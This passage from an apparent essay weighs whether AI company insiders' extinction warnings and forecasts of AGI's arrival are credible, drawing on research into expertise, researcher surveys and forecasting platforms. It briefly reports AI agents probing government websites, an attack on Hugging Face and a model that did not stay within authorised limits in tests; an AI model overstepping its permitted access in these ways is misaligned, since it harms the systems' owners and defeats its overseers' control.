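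Others who could still lose their jobs at AI companies supported Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% without stronger regulation or an agreement between companies to slow down. An employee who says, weeks before a share sale, that the company doesn't know how to control its product seems unlikely to help sell the shares.

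### Amodei's essay and the pauses

The weekend after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies jointly slow the development of the most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind agreed in writing, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*.

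These statements required little of the companies. A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does can continue as before until then, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued against a broad slowdown. The chief executives could therefore look responsible without slowing down. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic also committed itself, without waiting for others, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised to match this. That would carry some risk, since evaluators may find things the company would rather not publish, but it would hurt the company much less than delaying a product.

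OpenAI's pauses were more expensive, because its business depends on releasing models and its rivals were still releasing theirs. In August, Axios reported that the company had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

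Even so, the pauses are only moderate evidence that OpenAI's managers fear extinction. A company whose software has just broken into another company has ordinary reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. A manager who dismissed all talk of superintelligence might have made the same decision. The pauses do show that OpenAI had models it couldn't keep under control and was willing to lose money over it.

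Anthropic's record is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, compares two lists of the company's actions, one from Amodei and one from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Amodei's includes delaying the release of a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law. Calvin's includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law, and dropping the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. thezvi accepts that Anthropic made sacrifices in taking the actions on Amodei's list, but thinks circumstances forced it to take some of them.

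Calvin's list doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders are insincere. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the risks but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. Someone who reasons like this will warn and race at the same time. But the broken promise makes Anthropic's later warnings weaker evidence. While the promise stood, admitting that a model was dangerous could have forced the company to stop work, but now it can admit the same thing and continue.

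### Sincere people can still be wrong

A company insider who issues a warning may be insincere, sincere but mistaken because they belong to a closed group where everyone believes the same thing, or sincere and informed. Personal sacrifices, such as giving up money, are evidence only against insincerity, because people make them for false beliefs as readily as for true ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that an insincere speaker has a 5% chance of making a real sacrifice and a sincere one has a 50% chance, whether or not the sincere speaker is right.

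| Explanation | Probability before the sacrifice | Chance of the sacrifice | Probability after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insincere | 40% | 5% | 6% |
| Sincere but mistaken | 40% | 50% | 63% |
| Sincere and informed | 20% | 50% | 31% |

The speaker is more likely to be informed than before, but is still twice as likely to be mistaken as informed. Even if further sacrifices ruled out insincerity, the chance that the speaker is informed would only reach one in three.

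The effect on estimates of when AGI will arrive is smaller still. Suppose informed speakers warn 90% of the time if AGI is near and 10% of the time if it is far, while uninformed speakers warn 90% of the time in both cases. A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near should raise that to about 12% after hearing the warning, and to about 13% after also seeing the sacrifice. Proof that Coxon means what he says therefore adds about one percentage point.

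The fear also did not begin as marketing, since some warnings, such as Irving Good's in 1965, came before there was an industry. But an old and sincere belief may still be false, and there are good reasons to suspect that AI companies are closed groups. Muehlhauser expected AGI research to attract people who think AGI is near, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield much the same about jobs at AI companies. Prospect argues more harshly that technology companies have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

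Coxon's own history fits this suspicion to some extent. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined London's rationalist community, where AI risk was a familiar subject. At parties there he met people who went on to work at Anthropic. He told Mills that the company sometimes seemed to show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped it to justify pushing ahead. A group that can talk itself into exaggerated fears of its rivals can presumably do the same with its own product. But Coxon was not known at OpenAI for being especially worried about safety, and he stayed in pretraining when a friend urged him to leave it. He seems to have become alarmed over several years of watching the models improve faster than he expected, roughly as an informed person would.

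Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, dismissed Coxon anyway, saying that asking him about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison is unfair on timing, since pretraining is one of the main things that make models more capable, and Coxon had seen how fast it was improving. It is fairer on whether such models would kill anyone.

People outside the companies often disagree with those inside. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that today's systems are "nowhere near" people's general capabilities. In a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the respondents hadn't seen the models of 2026, and academics who talk mainly to other academics can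 also form a closed group.

Outsiders need claims they can check to tell an informed group from a mistaken one. Amodei made one in September 2026 when he warned, as Mint reported, that in six months to a year AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. That period ends in September 2027, but the word "could" makes the warning harder to check, because if nothing has happened by then, he can still say that it was possible.

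## What expertise in building AGI would consist of

Before we know whether Amodei's warning will come true, we can ask whether people in his position have had a chance to become good at such predictions. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that this kind of expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

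### When experts judge well

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out two of these conditions. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often make good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails. He first saw this in himself as a young man in the Israeli army, when he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, but results from the training school showed that his predictions were practically worthless.

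Kahneman and Klein agreed that the environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and that the expert needs long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition, and Kahneman and Klein call the environment they work in "zero-validity". They cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also give the example that the twentieth century would surely have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

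The date of AGI depends partly on historical events, since a war or a panic among investors could delay it by years. It also depends on engineering, which is more regular. An expert's confidence doesn't help a listener tell whether the expert is relying on knowledge of history or of engineering, because people without skill can feel just as sure as people with it.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers studying expertise had paid too little attention to the task. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. He also listed task features that separate the two groups. The table gives some of them, and its last column gives a judgement of how each applies to predicting when AGI will arrive.

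| Experts tend to do well when | They tend to do badly when | Dating AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the task repeats | the task is unique | unique |
| feedback is available | there is no feedback | none until AGI arrives |
| the thing they judge stays the same | it keeps changing | changes every few months |
| they judge things | they judge people's behaviour | both |
| they can break the problem into parts | they can't | partly possible |

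On most rows, somebody who predicts when AGI will arrive looks more like an intelligence analyst than a livestock judge. The last row gives more reason for hope. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists of professions because they are good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Auditors may judge unpaid invoices well but miss signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm, so it makes sense to ask which parts of the AGI question somebody might be good at.

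### Doing the work and discussing it

A person can also understand a field without being able to work in it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to do the work contributory expertise and the ability to discuss it competently interactional expertise. Collins discovered the difference when he studied gravitational-wave physicists. He had no physics beyond school, but after years among them he could keep up with their conversation well enough that a listener would have had trouble telling who the outsider was. "They are never going to give me a job," he says in Crease's *Physics World* column on experts (2007).

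*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. Physicists had tested a detector 40 metres long, and LIGO was building detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that the small detector had already reduced noise to about the level required, and that the hundredfold increase in length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins, drawing on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked whether the small detector had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the machine. It hadn't, although the large ones would need it. Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new noise, but thought that removing it would be boring, hard work rather than a fundamental problem.

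AI researchers have much the same argument about whether methods that work in a small model will work in one a hundred times larger. An outsider with years of contact could ask a good question about that, as Collins did, without knowing the answer. Collins later tried to use his knowledge of physics to work out some principles of data analysis himself. This led to another heated argument with the physicists, and he has since called the attempt futile.

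Collins also passed a test in which he answered questions as if he were a gravitational-wave physicist. He had by then spent nearly a decade in the field, and the rules banned questions that needed mathematics. Few commentators on AI have put in that much time. Collins and Evans suspect that such knowledge decays without regular contact with people who do the work, and they warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. Both are probably risks for anyone who learned about AI from one good book in 2014.

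Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds their scheme useful but inconsistent and vague in places. A reviewer of their book in American Scientist objects that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but works less well when many specialties compete over it. Many specialties compete over the date of AGI, so it makes more sense to look for contributory expertise in parts of the problem than in building AGI as a whole.

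### Six kinds of knowledge

"When will AGI be built?" breaks down into at least six questions, and different people are in a position to answer each.

The people who know most about training frontier models (the most capable models of their time) work at a handful of companies. Of everyone discussed here, they are the most like Klein's fire commanders, because they can try an idea on a small model, see within days whether it helped, and repeat this many times. The largest training runs are much rarer, so even these people have had little practice with them.

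It is far harder to learn from experience which abilities are still missing and how difficult they will be to build. AI researchers and cognitive scientists both study this. But a researcher who says that machines lack common sense, for example, may wait ten years to find out whether that was a serious obstacle. Somebody who believes that only three abilities are missing can't confirm it until someone builds a machine with all three and sees whether it is AGI.

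Another part is how ability grows with computing power and data. A framework published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treats progress in training methods as if it were extra computing power:

effective computing power = quality of software × physical computing power

If software improves tenfold over five years, one calculation at the end does as much as ten did at the beginning. Specialists at the laboratories can test this sort of relationship on small models and check it when a large run finishes. This gives them good feedback on how well a model learns its training task, but worse feedback on what that means for an ability such as managing a research project. The framework also assumes that AGI will come from improving and enlarging current systems, so anyone who uses it has already taken a position on what those systems lack.

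Chip makers, electricity companies and investors know what chips, power and money will be available. They soon learn from orders and quarterly accounts when they are wrong, so their forecasts are useful for perhaps two or three years ahead. Kahneman and Klein warn that a financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will sell its products, but not whether its shares are cheap. Similarly, somebody who knows how many chips the factories can make next year may have no idea whether investors will still be paying for them in 2032.

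Managers of large engineering projects know how long such projects take, which is usually longer than advocates promise. The feedback is unmistakable but slow, because a career may include only a dozen such projects.

Finally, expertise would include turning all this into calibrated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters can learn this from daily results, and superforecasters from hundreds of questions about the news. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, publishing AI papers doesn't teach this skill, because a researcher can specialize in one type of algorithm without being good at thinking about trends across the field. Weather forecasters do worse with hail than with temperature, and the same article cautions that people who forecast current events well may not be good at forecasting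 distant and radically new ones.

The next table compares what Hawking, Musk and Russell would have known in 2014 with what an engineer who trains models at a leading laboratory in 2026 would know. It is a rough judgement based on their careers.

| Knowledge | Hawking | Musk | Russell | Laboratory engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training frontier models | Almost none | What he saw and heard at DeepMind | The principles, but little practice | Daily practice |
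| Missing abilities | Public arguments only | Second-hand | Strong; he could name gaps across the field | Strong on the failures of current models |
| Growth with computing power and data | Physical limits | Little | Little, as few people had measured it | Strong, including unpublished results |
| Chips, power and money | Little | Strong on money and factories | Little | Partial, from the employer's plans |
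| Length of large projects | Little | Strong, but inclined to optimism | Little | Some |
| Calibrated probabilities | No known record | No known record; both his dates later passed | No known record | Usually no known record |

Musk looks better here than critics who called him an outsider allowed, and the engineer looks worse than many listeners would assume. Some arithmetic shows how much the gaps matter. If AGI will come from more effective computing power, then:

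years to AGI = tenfold increases still needed ÷ tenfold increases per year

If AGI needs 3 to 12 more tenfold increases, and these happen at a rate of 0.5 to 1 a year, then AGI is 3 to 24 years away. (These numbers are invented, although Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the recent rate at about one a year.) An engineer who knew that the rate would be exactly 1 could narrow the range to 3 to 12 years. Someone who knew that exactly 6 increases were needed could narrow it further, to 6 to 12 years. But the number needed depends on which abilities are missing and how hard they are, and that is where experts get the worst feedback. The engineer's excellent knowledge of training therefore narrows the date less than one would hope.

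### Whether skill in narrow AI carries over

In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers to ask about the risks of AI. *Interview series on risks from AI*, the page that collects the results, reproduces his email, in which he asked for each person's opinion "as a noted expert". He sent it to AI researchers such as Nils Nilsson, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, but also to the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He asked by what year they gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI about as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked whether such an AI could improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years, and how likely human extinction was within a century. None of the recipients could have had practice and feedback on all of these questions.

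When some of the researchers replied that things would be fine, readers argued about whether that should reassure anyone. One thought it should hardly matter, because narrow AI and general AI were different subjects with misleadingly similar names, and experts are notorious for overestimating how far their expertise extends. He would have been much more scared if a respected researcher on general AI had been as calm, because people who deny a threat are less likely to prevent it. Kruel answered that he had chosen people mainly for their influence on students and colleagues, and that nobody could tell who would have the one important insight that led to something dangerous.

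The reader was right that a title such as "AI researcher" was little proof of expertise on AGI in 2011. Someone who wrote software to plan delivery routes had no special knowledge of how machines might learn to do everything else. But he was wrong about which researchers had relevant expertise. The general-purpose chatbots of the 2020s grew out of research on neural networks and on predicting text, which many people in 2011 would have called narrow AI. Specialists in those two subjects had relevant skills, while some people who called themselves AGI researchers were working on designs that led nowhere.

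Whether today's skills will carry over depends on how much AGI will resemble today's systems. If more computing power and better training are enough to produce AGI, the laboratory engineers are already practising on early versions of it. If AGI needs a different design, they may be in the position of the route planners. Experts disagree about which is true, and the engineers' expertise was supposed to help settle that dispute, but a listener has to take a side in it before fully crediting their expertise.

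### Tomasik's chart

The essayist Brian Tomasik considered another kind of experience, work on commercial software. A chart on his website, Reducing Suffering (2014), places 23 people by their years of such work and by whether they expected a gradual takeoff or a "hard takeoff", in which AGI would improve too fast for anyone to respond or compete. The people with decades of experience leaned towards a gradual takeoff. Dean Horak, with 37 years in software, expected AGI to arrive gradually and merge with human life, and Matt Mahoney, with 30, thought that automating all paid work would take decades of global effort. At the other end of the chart, Tomasik could find no industry-scale software project that Nick Bostrom had worked on. Max Tegmark, whose book suggested a takeoff of "hours or seconds", had written and sold a word processor with a friend while still at school.

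Experience might explain this pattern. Programmers learn that large systems break in unexpected places and that the last tenth of a project can take as long as the rest, so they may doubt that a machine could rewrite itself into a superintelligence over a weekend. People who have mostly thought about AI mathematically or philosophically have had less chance to learn this.

But Tomasik said he put the chart together in a few hours. He chose people whose opinions he already knew, and he had to guess at some of the numbers. Bill Gates worked full-time at Microsoft for about 33 years, mostly not as a programmer, so Tomasik arbitrarily counted about 20 of those years. He put Musk among the believers in a hard takeoff only because Musk expected AGI soon and feared what would follow. Gates and Paul Christiano are also clear exceptions. Gates, despite his experience, expected AGI to become extremely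 powerful very quickly, while Christiano, then a graduate student, thought a sudden jump very unlikely.

The pattern could also be due to people's age or social circle. Tomasik noted that people worried about a hard takeoff were mostly in their twenties and thirties and belonged to a few organisations, such as MIRI, while the other camp was older and had different social circles. Experience increases with age, so the chart can't separate what people learned at work from the influence of their age or friends. Another participant, Roman Yampolskiy, thought that long experience might even be a hindrance. When he asked Uber drivers whether self-driving cars worried them, they either said no or had no idea what he was talking about.

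Another critic complained that the chart measured the wrong skill. It ranked Musk below Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, although Musk had repeatedly built things that others doubted and Goertzel's AI companies had failed. One of those companies, Webmind, had worked on much the same products and research that Google later succeeded with. Goertzel apparently understood the technology's direction better than its timing, and Tomasik partly accepted the point. He thought Goertzel's dates for AGI were far too early, but that Goertzel understood thinking better than Musk did.

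Even a much better chart would be little help in judging whether AGI is near, because the speed of a takeoff is separate from its date. Bostrom, for example, thought human-level AI might take up to a century but that superhuman AI would probably follow soon after.

### Detailed models and forecasting skill

If nobody has all six kinds of knowledge, a listener may have to choose between someone with a detailed theory of how AGI will work and someone with a good record of forecasting other things. One participant in an online debate about when AGI will arrive preferred a single expert with a detailed model to all the world's forecasters who lacked one. A rule of thumb such as "projects run late" helps only if you know what the project is. He argued that political forecasters have a reasonable idea of how their system works, but that most people who predict when AGI will arrive have no idea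 how it would work.

This is a good argument for wanting a model, but a model may consist largely of guesses. Forethought, a research group, has modelled what would happen once AI systems could do AI research by themselves. Much depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. Progress keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Forethought estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress will speed up with a probability of about 60%. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 60% follows from the ends of the range:

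P(*r* > 1) = ln(3.6 ÷ 1) ÷ ln(3.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 58%

If the lower end were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the answer would be 44%, and "probably" would become "probably not". Forethought says that its estimate of another important input, how far AI software can improve before it reaches its limits, involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

Kahneman and Klein report that simple formulas often beat human experts when the signs available for a prediction are weak, mainly because formulas are consistent. They add that building one requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. A bank has these for loans, but there are no similar cases for AGI, and people don't agree on what outcome to measure.

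A model is still useful because critics can see which number to dispute, and some of its numbers can turn out wrong long before AGI arrives. The modeller needs forecasting skill to decide how wide the ranges for those numbers should be. Preferring a single theorist would be reasonable if theorists knew how uncertain they were, but building theories gives them little practice at judging their own uncertainty.

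### Whether an expertise is forming now

The features that make a task hard for experts can change. Early blacksmiths worked with unpredictable materials and had few ways to test them, and a modern metallurgist would consider their predictions poor. Real expertise in steel became possible as people learned to measure and repeat the process of making it. AI forecasting may be at an early stage of a similar development.

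METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It calls this the model's time horizon, and measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is almost six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months. METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, but about 196 days for the period since 2019.

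These two rates make different predictions possible. Starting from GPT-5, the slower rate implied a horizon of about 8 hours by March 2026, and the faster one about 20. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. A forecaster who had relied on the slower rate therefore learned within months that progress had been faster, whereas a researcher who gave a date for AGI in 1990 might never have received such a clear correction. (METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20% that March, which isn't enough to rescue the slower rate.)

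METR also said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The faster rate implies that models will manage a month of work, about 160 hours, around December 2026, and the slower rate implies mid-2028. Unless someone builds much longer tests, nobody will be able to say with confidence which date was closer.

The laboratories publish figures that have no such ceiling yet, but outsiders can't easily check them. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Forecasters can learn to predict this figure if the same people measure it the same way every year. But Anthropic decides what counts as leading, and it used its own models to make the ratings. In the same month, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".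 Forecasters who get good at predicting such announcements may be learning about AI research, or about how companies describe it.

Feedback can also mislead when a prediction helps make itself come true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. Similarly, when the head of an AI company predicts rapid progress, investors may give the company money for more chips, and the chips may produce the progress. The company head may then conclude that he understands where the technology is going, when he mostly understands how to raise money, and he would discover the mistake only when the money ran short.

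Some people are probably becoming real experts at predicting how AI will score on known tests over the next year or two, and they should carry more weight on that question than Hawking or Musk did in 2014. But they have had only a few years of practice, none of it involving AGI. Kahneman and Klein mention experienced firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost some of their protection against heat. The firefighters knew a great deal about fires, but they had had no chance to learn how that building would behave.

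## Which groups have predicted AI progress best

Nobody can check a predicted date for AGI before AGI arrives. But people who give such dates have also predicted smaller advances, such as when AI would write simple programs, and many of those predictions can now be checked. They have also changed their AGI dates over the years, which shows whether the technology moved faster or slower than they expected.

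### Experts and amateurs

The report Brooks cited in 2014 was Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), which covers 95 predictions going back to 1950. Many of them put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predicted dates were no different from other people's was a mistake. AI Impacts later noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't sort people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that the finding was an error.

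AI Impacts then sorted the predictions by profession and found that people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and about sixty years among the least optimistic. Muehlhauser's selection effect would produce such a gap, and so would inside knowledge. Later events support both explanations a little. The LessWrong participant who expected his own group to reach better-than-human performance by 2018 was wrong. Legg's date of the mid-2020s looks much better, because by 2026 some AI researchers thought that AGI already existed.

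### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts also runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace writes in its *FAQ* that she has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the results of the 2024 survey, which came out only in September 2026. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 answers, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

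The surveys described human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which each had a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers.

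| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a set of tasks, so an AI that can do every task can do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep anyway, or that they may not have thought very carefully.

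They may also have misread the question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts defined it by what machines "could be built" to do, whether or not anybody uses them. If a published review can get this wrong, a busy researcher filling in a survey can too. (Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND review, so the slip may not have been a human one.)

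The 2023 survey contained another contradiction. Respondents gave a 25% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033. An AI that can do every task can do that job, so the second estimate should have been at least about 25%.

The form of the question affects the answer even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked some people in what year the chance would reach a given level, and asked others what the chance would be by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

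As Adamczewski (2024) describes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, turning the answers into a single date also takes some guesswork. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. To estimate when the chance reaches 50%, the analyst has to extend the curve beyond those answers. A straight line reaches 50% after 100 years. A curve that gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, fits the three answers almost as well but takes about 124 years.

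So a journalist could correctly report either 2042 or 2098 as the year AI researchers expect human-level AI, citing the same survey. The direction of change is more reliable than either date, because both estimates moved earlier in every round shown.

The sample probably also makes the survey's dates later than those the whole field would give. The leading companies now publish less at the venues where the organisers found researchers' addresses, so their staff are probably under-represented. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. The survey answers were also more than 18 months old when published.

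Smaller surveys help explain why researchers disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers, about 10% of the people Field emailed. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. Either they were thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI, or they hadn't compared their two answers.

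Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. This idea is basic to the argument that AGI would be dangerous, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. Some researchers may therefore be calm because they have not encountered the arguments, though worried people also have more reason to read them. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through one fellowship in Cambridge, and they knew slightly less than the others about established machine-learning methods.

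Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing methods could produce AGI. In a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough. Neither question asked when AGI would arrive, though people often quote such results as if they were predictions of a late date. A researcher can believe that something important is missing and still expect somebody to find it soon.

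Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, taken in the first nine days of October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of those polled, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which makes 66% in all. Yet 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must think that the breakthrough has already happened or will come within five years.

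Researchers gave the dates of 2042 and about 2028 less than two years apart. Part of the difference probably reflects a real change in researchers' views, since AI improved a great deal in that time. But the dates are for different achievements, and matching one well-trained person is much easier than beating everyone at everything. The 103 people who answered an online poll also may not resemble the 1,580 in the other survey.

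### What forecasters say

Superforecasters know less about AI than researchers do, but they have shown that they can assign sensible probabilities on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought superforecasters and specialists together in the 2022 tournament that produced the extinction estimates discussed earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048 that year. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with exceptional records, gave a 25% chance by about 2029, using the same definition of AGI.

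Both groups had predicted current events well, but their forecasts were almost two decades apart. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which accounts for some of the gap. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely, which may have made them better informed, or may mean that people already impressed by AI had chosen to join. One of the team's leaders, Eli Lifland, now forecasts for the AI Futures Project. In November 2026 the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is a different event from AGI, but anyone who expects one in 2027 also expects AGI fairly soon.

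Anyone can make predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its main question about AGI requires a system to pass four tests, one of which involves handling physical objects. The median forecast was 50 years away in 2020, but by December 2024 it had fallen to 2031. It then stopped falling, and on 26 July 2026 the site listed October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The test with physical objects may be holding the date back, because robotics has lagged behind the rest of AI. The forecast date could therefore be later than the arrival of an AI that does most office work. It could also be too early, because the definition doesn't require an AI to work on long projects or have new scientific ideas. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

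The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the panel also includes superforecasters. The survey of April and May 2026 used a very demanding definition of AGI, which had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

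Those dates come with a condition that headlines can easily lose. They assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore lower than 50%:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) ≈ 80% × 50% = 40%

This is approximate, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. But it means the typical expert on the panel thought AGI was slightly more likely to come after 2050 than before.

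Critics have also found a serious problem with one of the panel's questions. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compress years of research into days or weeks and develop new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but the question hadn't asked for the scenario's probability.

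Answers to these two questions can differ greatly. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid". Panellists might also choose "rapid" as the closest match even if it fits poorly, for example in a world with no new cure for cancer. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misdescribing the question. The institute corrected its wording after complaints from a blogger called titotal and others, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

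The 2026 question about AGI is better in one respect, because it asks whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so an expert who expects a 23% minority to say yes has to count that as a no. But experts still partly have to predict what other experts will admit. If the Cybernews poll is any guide, the first AGI may exist for years while most experts deny it.

Changing how people express a probability can affect their estimates even more than changing the question. According to titotal, members of the public in an earlier study gave estimates of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of 750,000, depending on whether they answered in percentages or in odds such as "1 in 1,000". The effect is probably largest for probabilities near zero, and it should be smaller for a median date.

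### What company leaders say

Company leaders have given the earliest dates. In January 2025, 80,000 Hours summarised their forecasts as AGI in two to five years, with perhaps a 25% chance by 2026, though the leaders seldom defined AGI precisely. A year later, Sarma and colleagues wrote that some laboratory leaders expected it in one to four years, or between 2027 and 2030.

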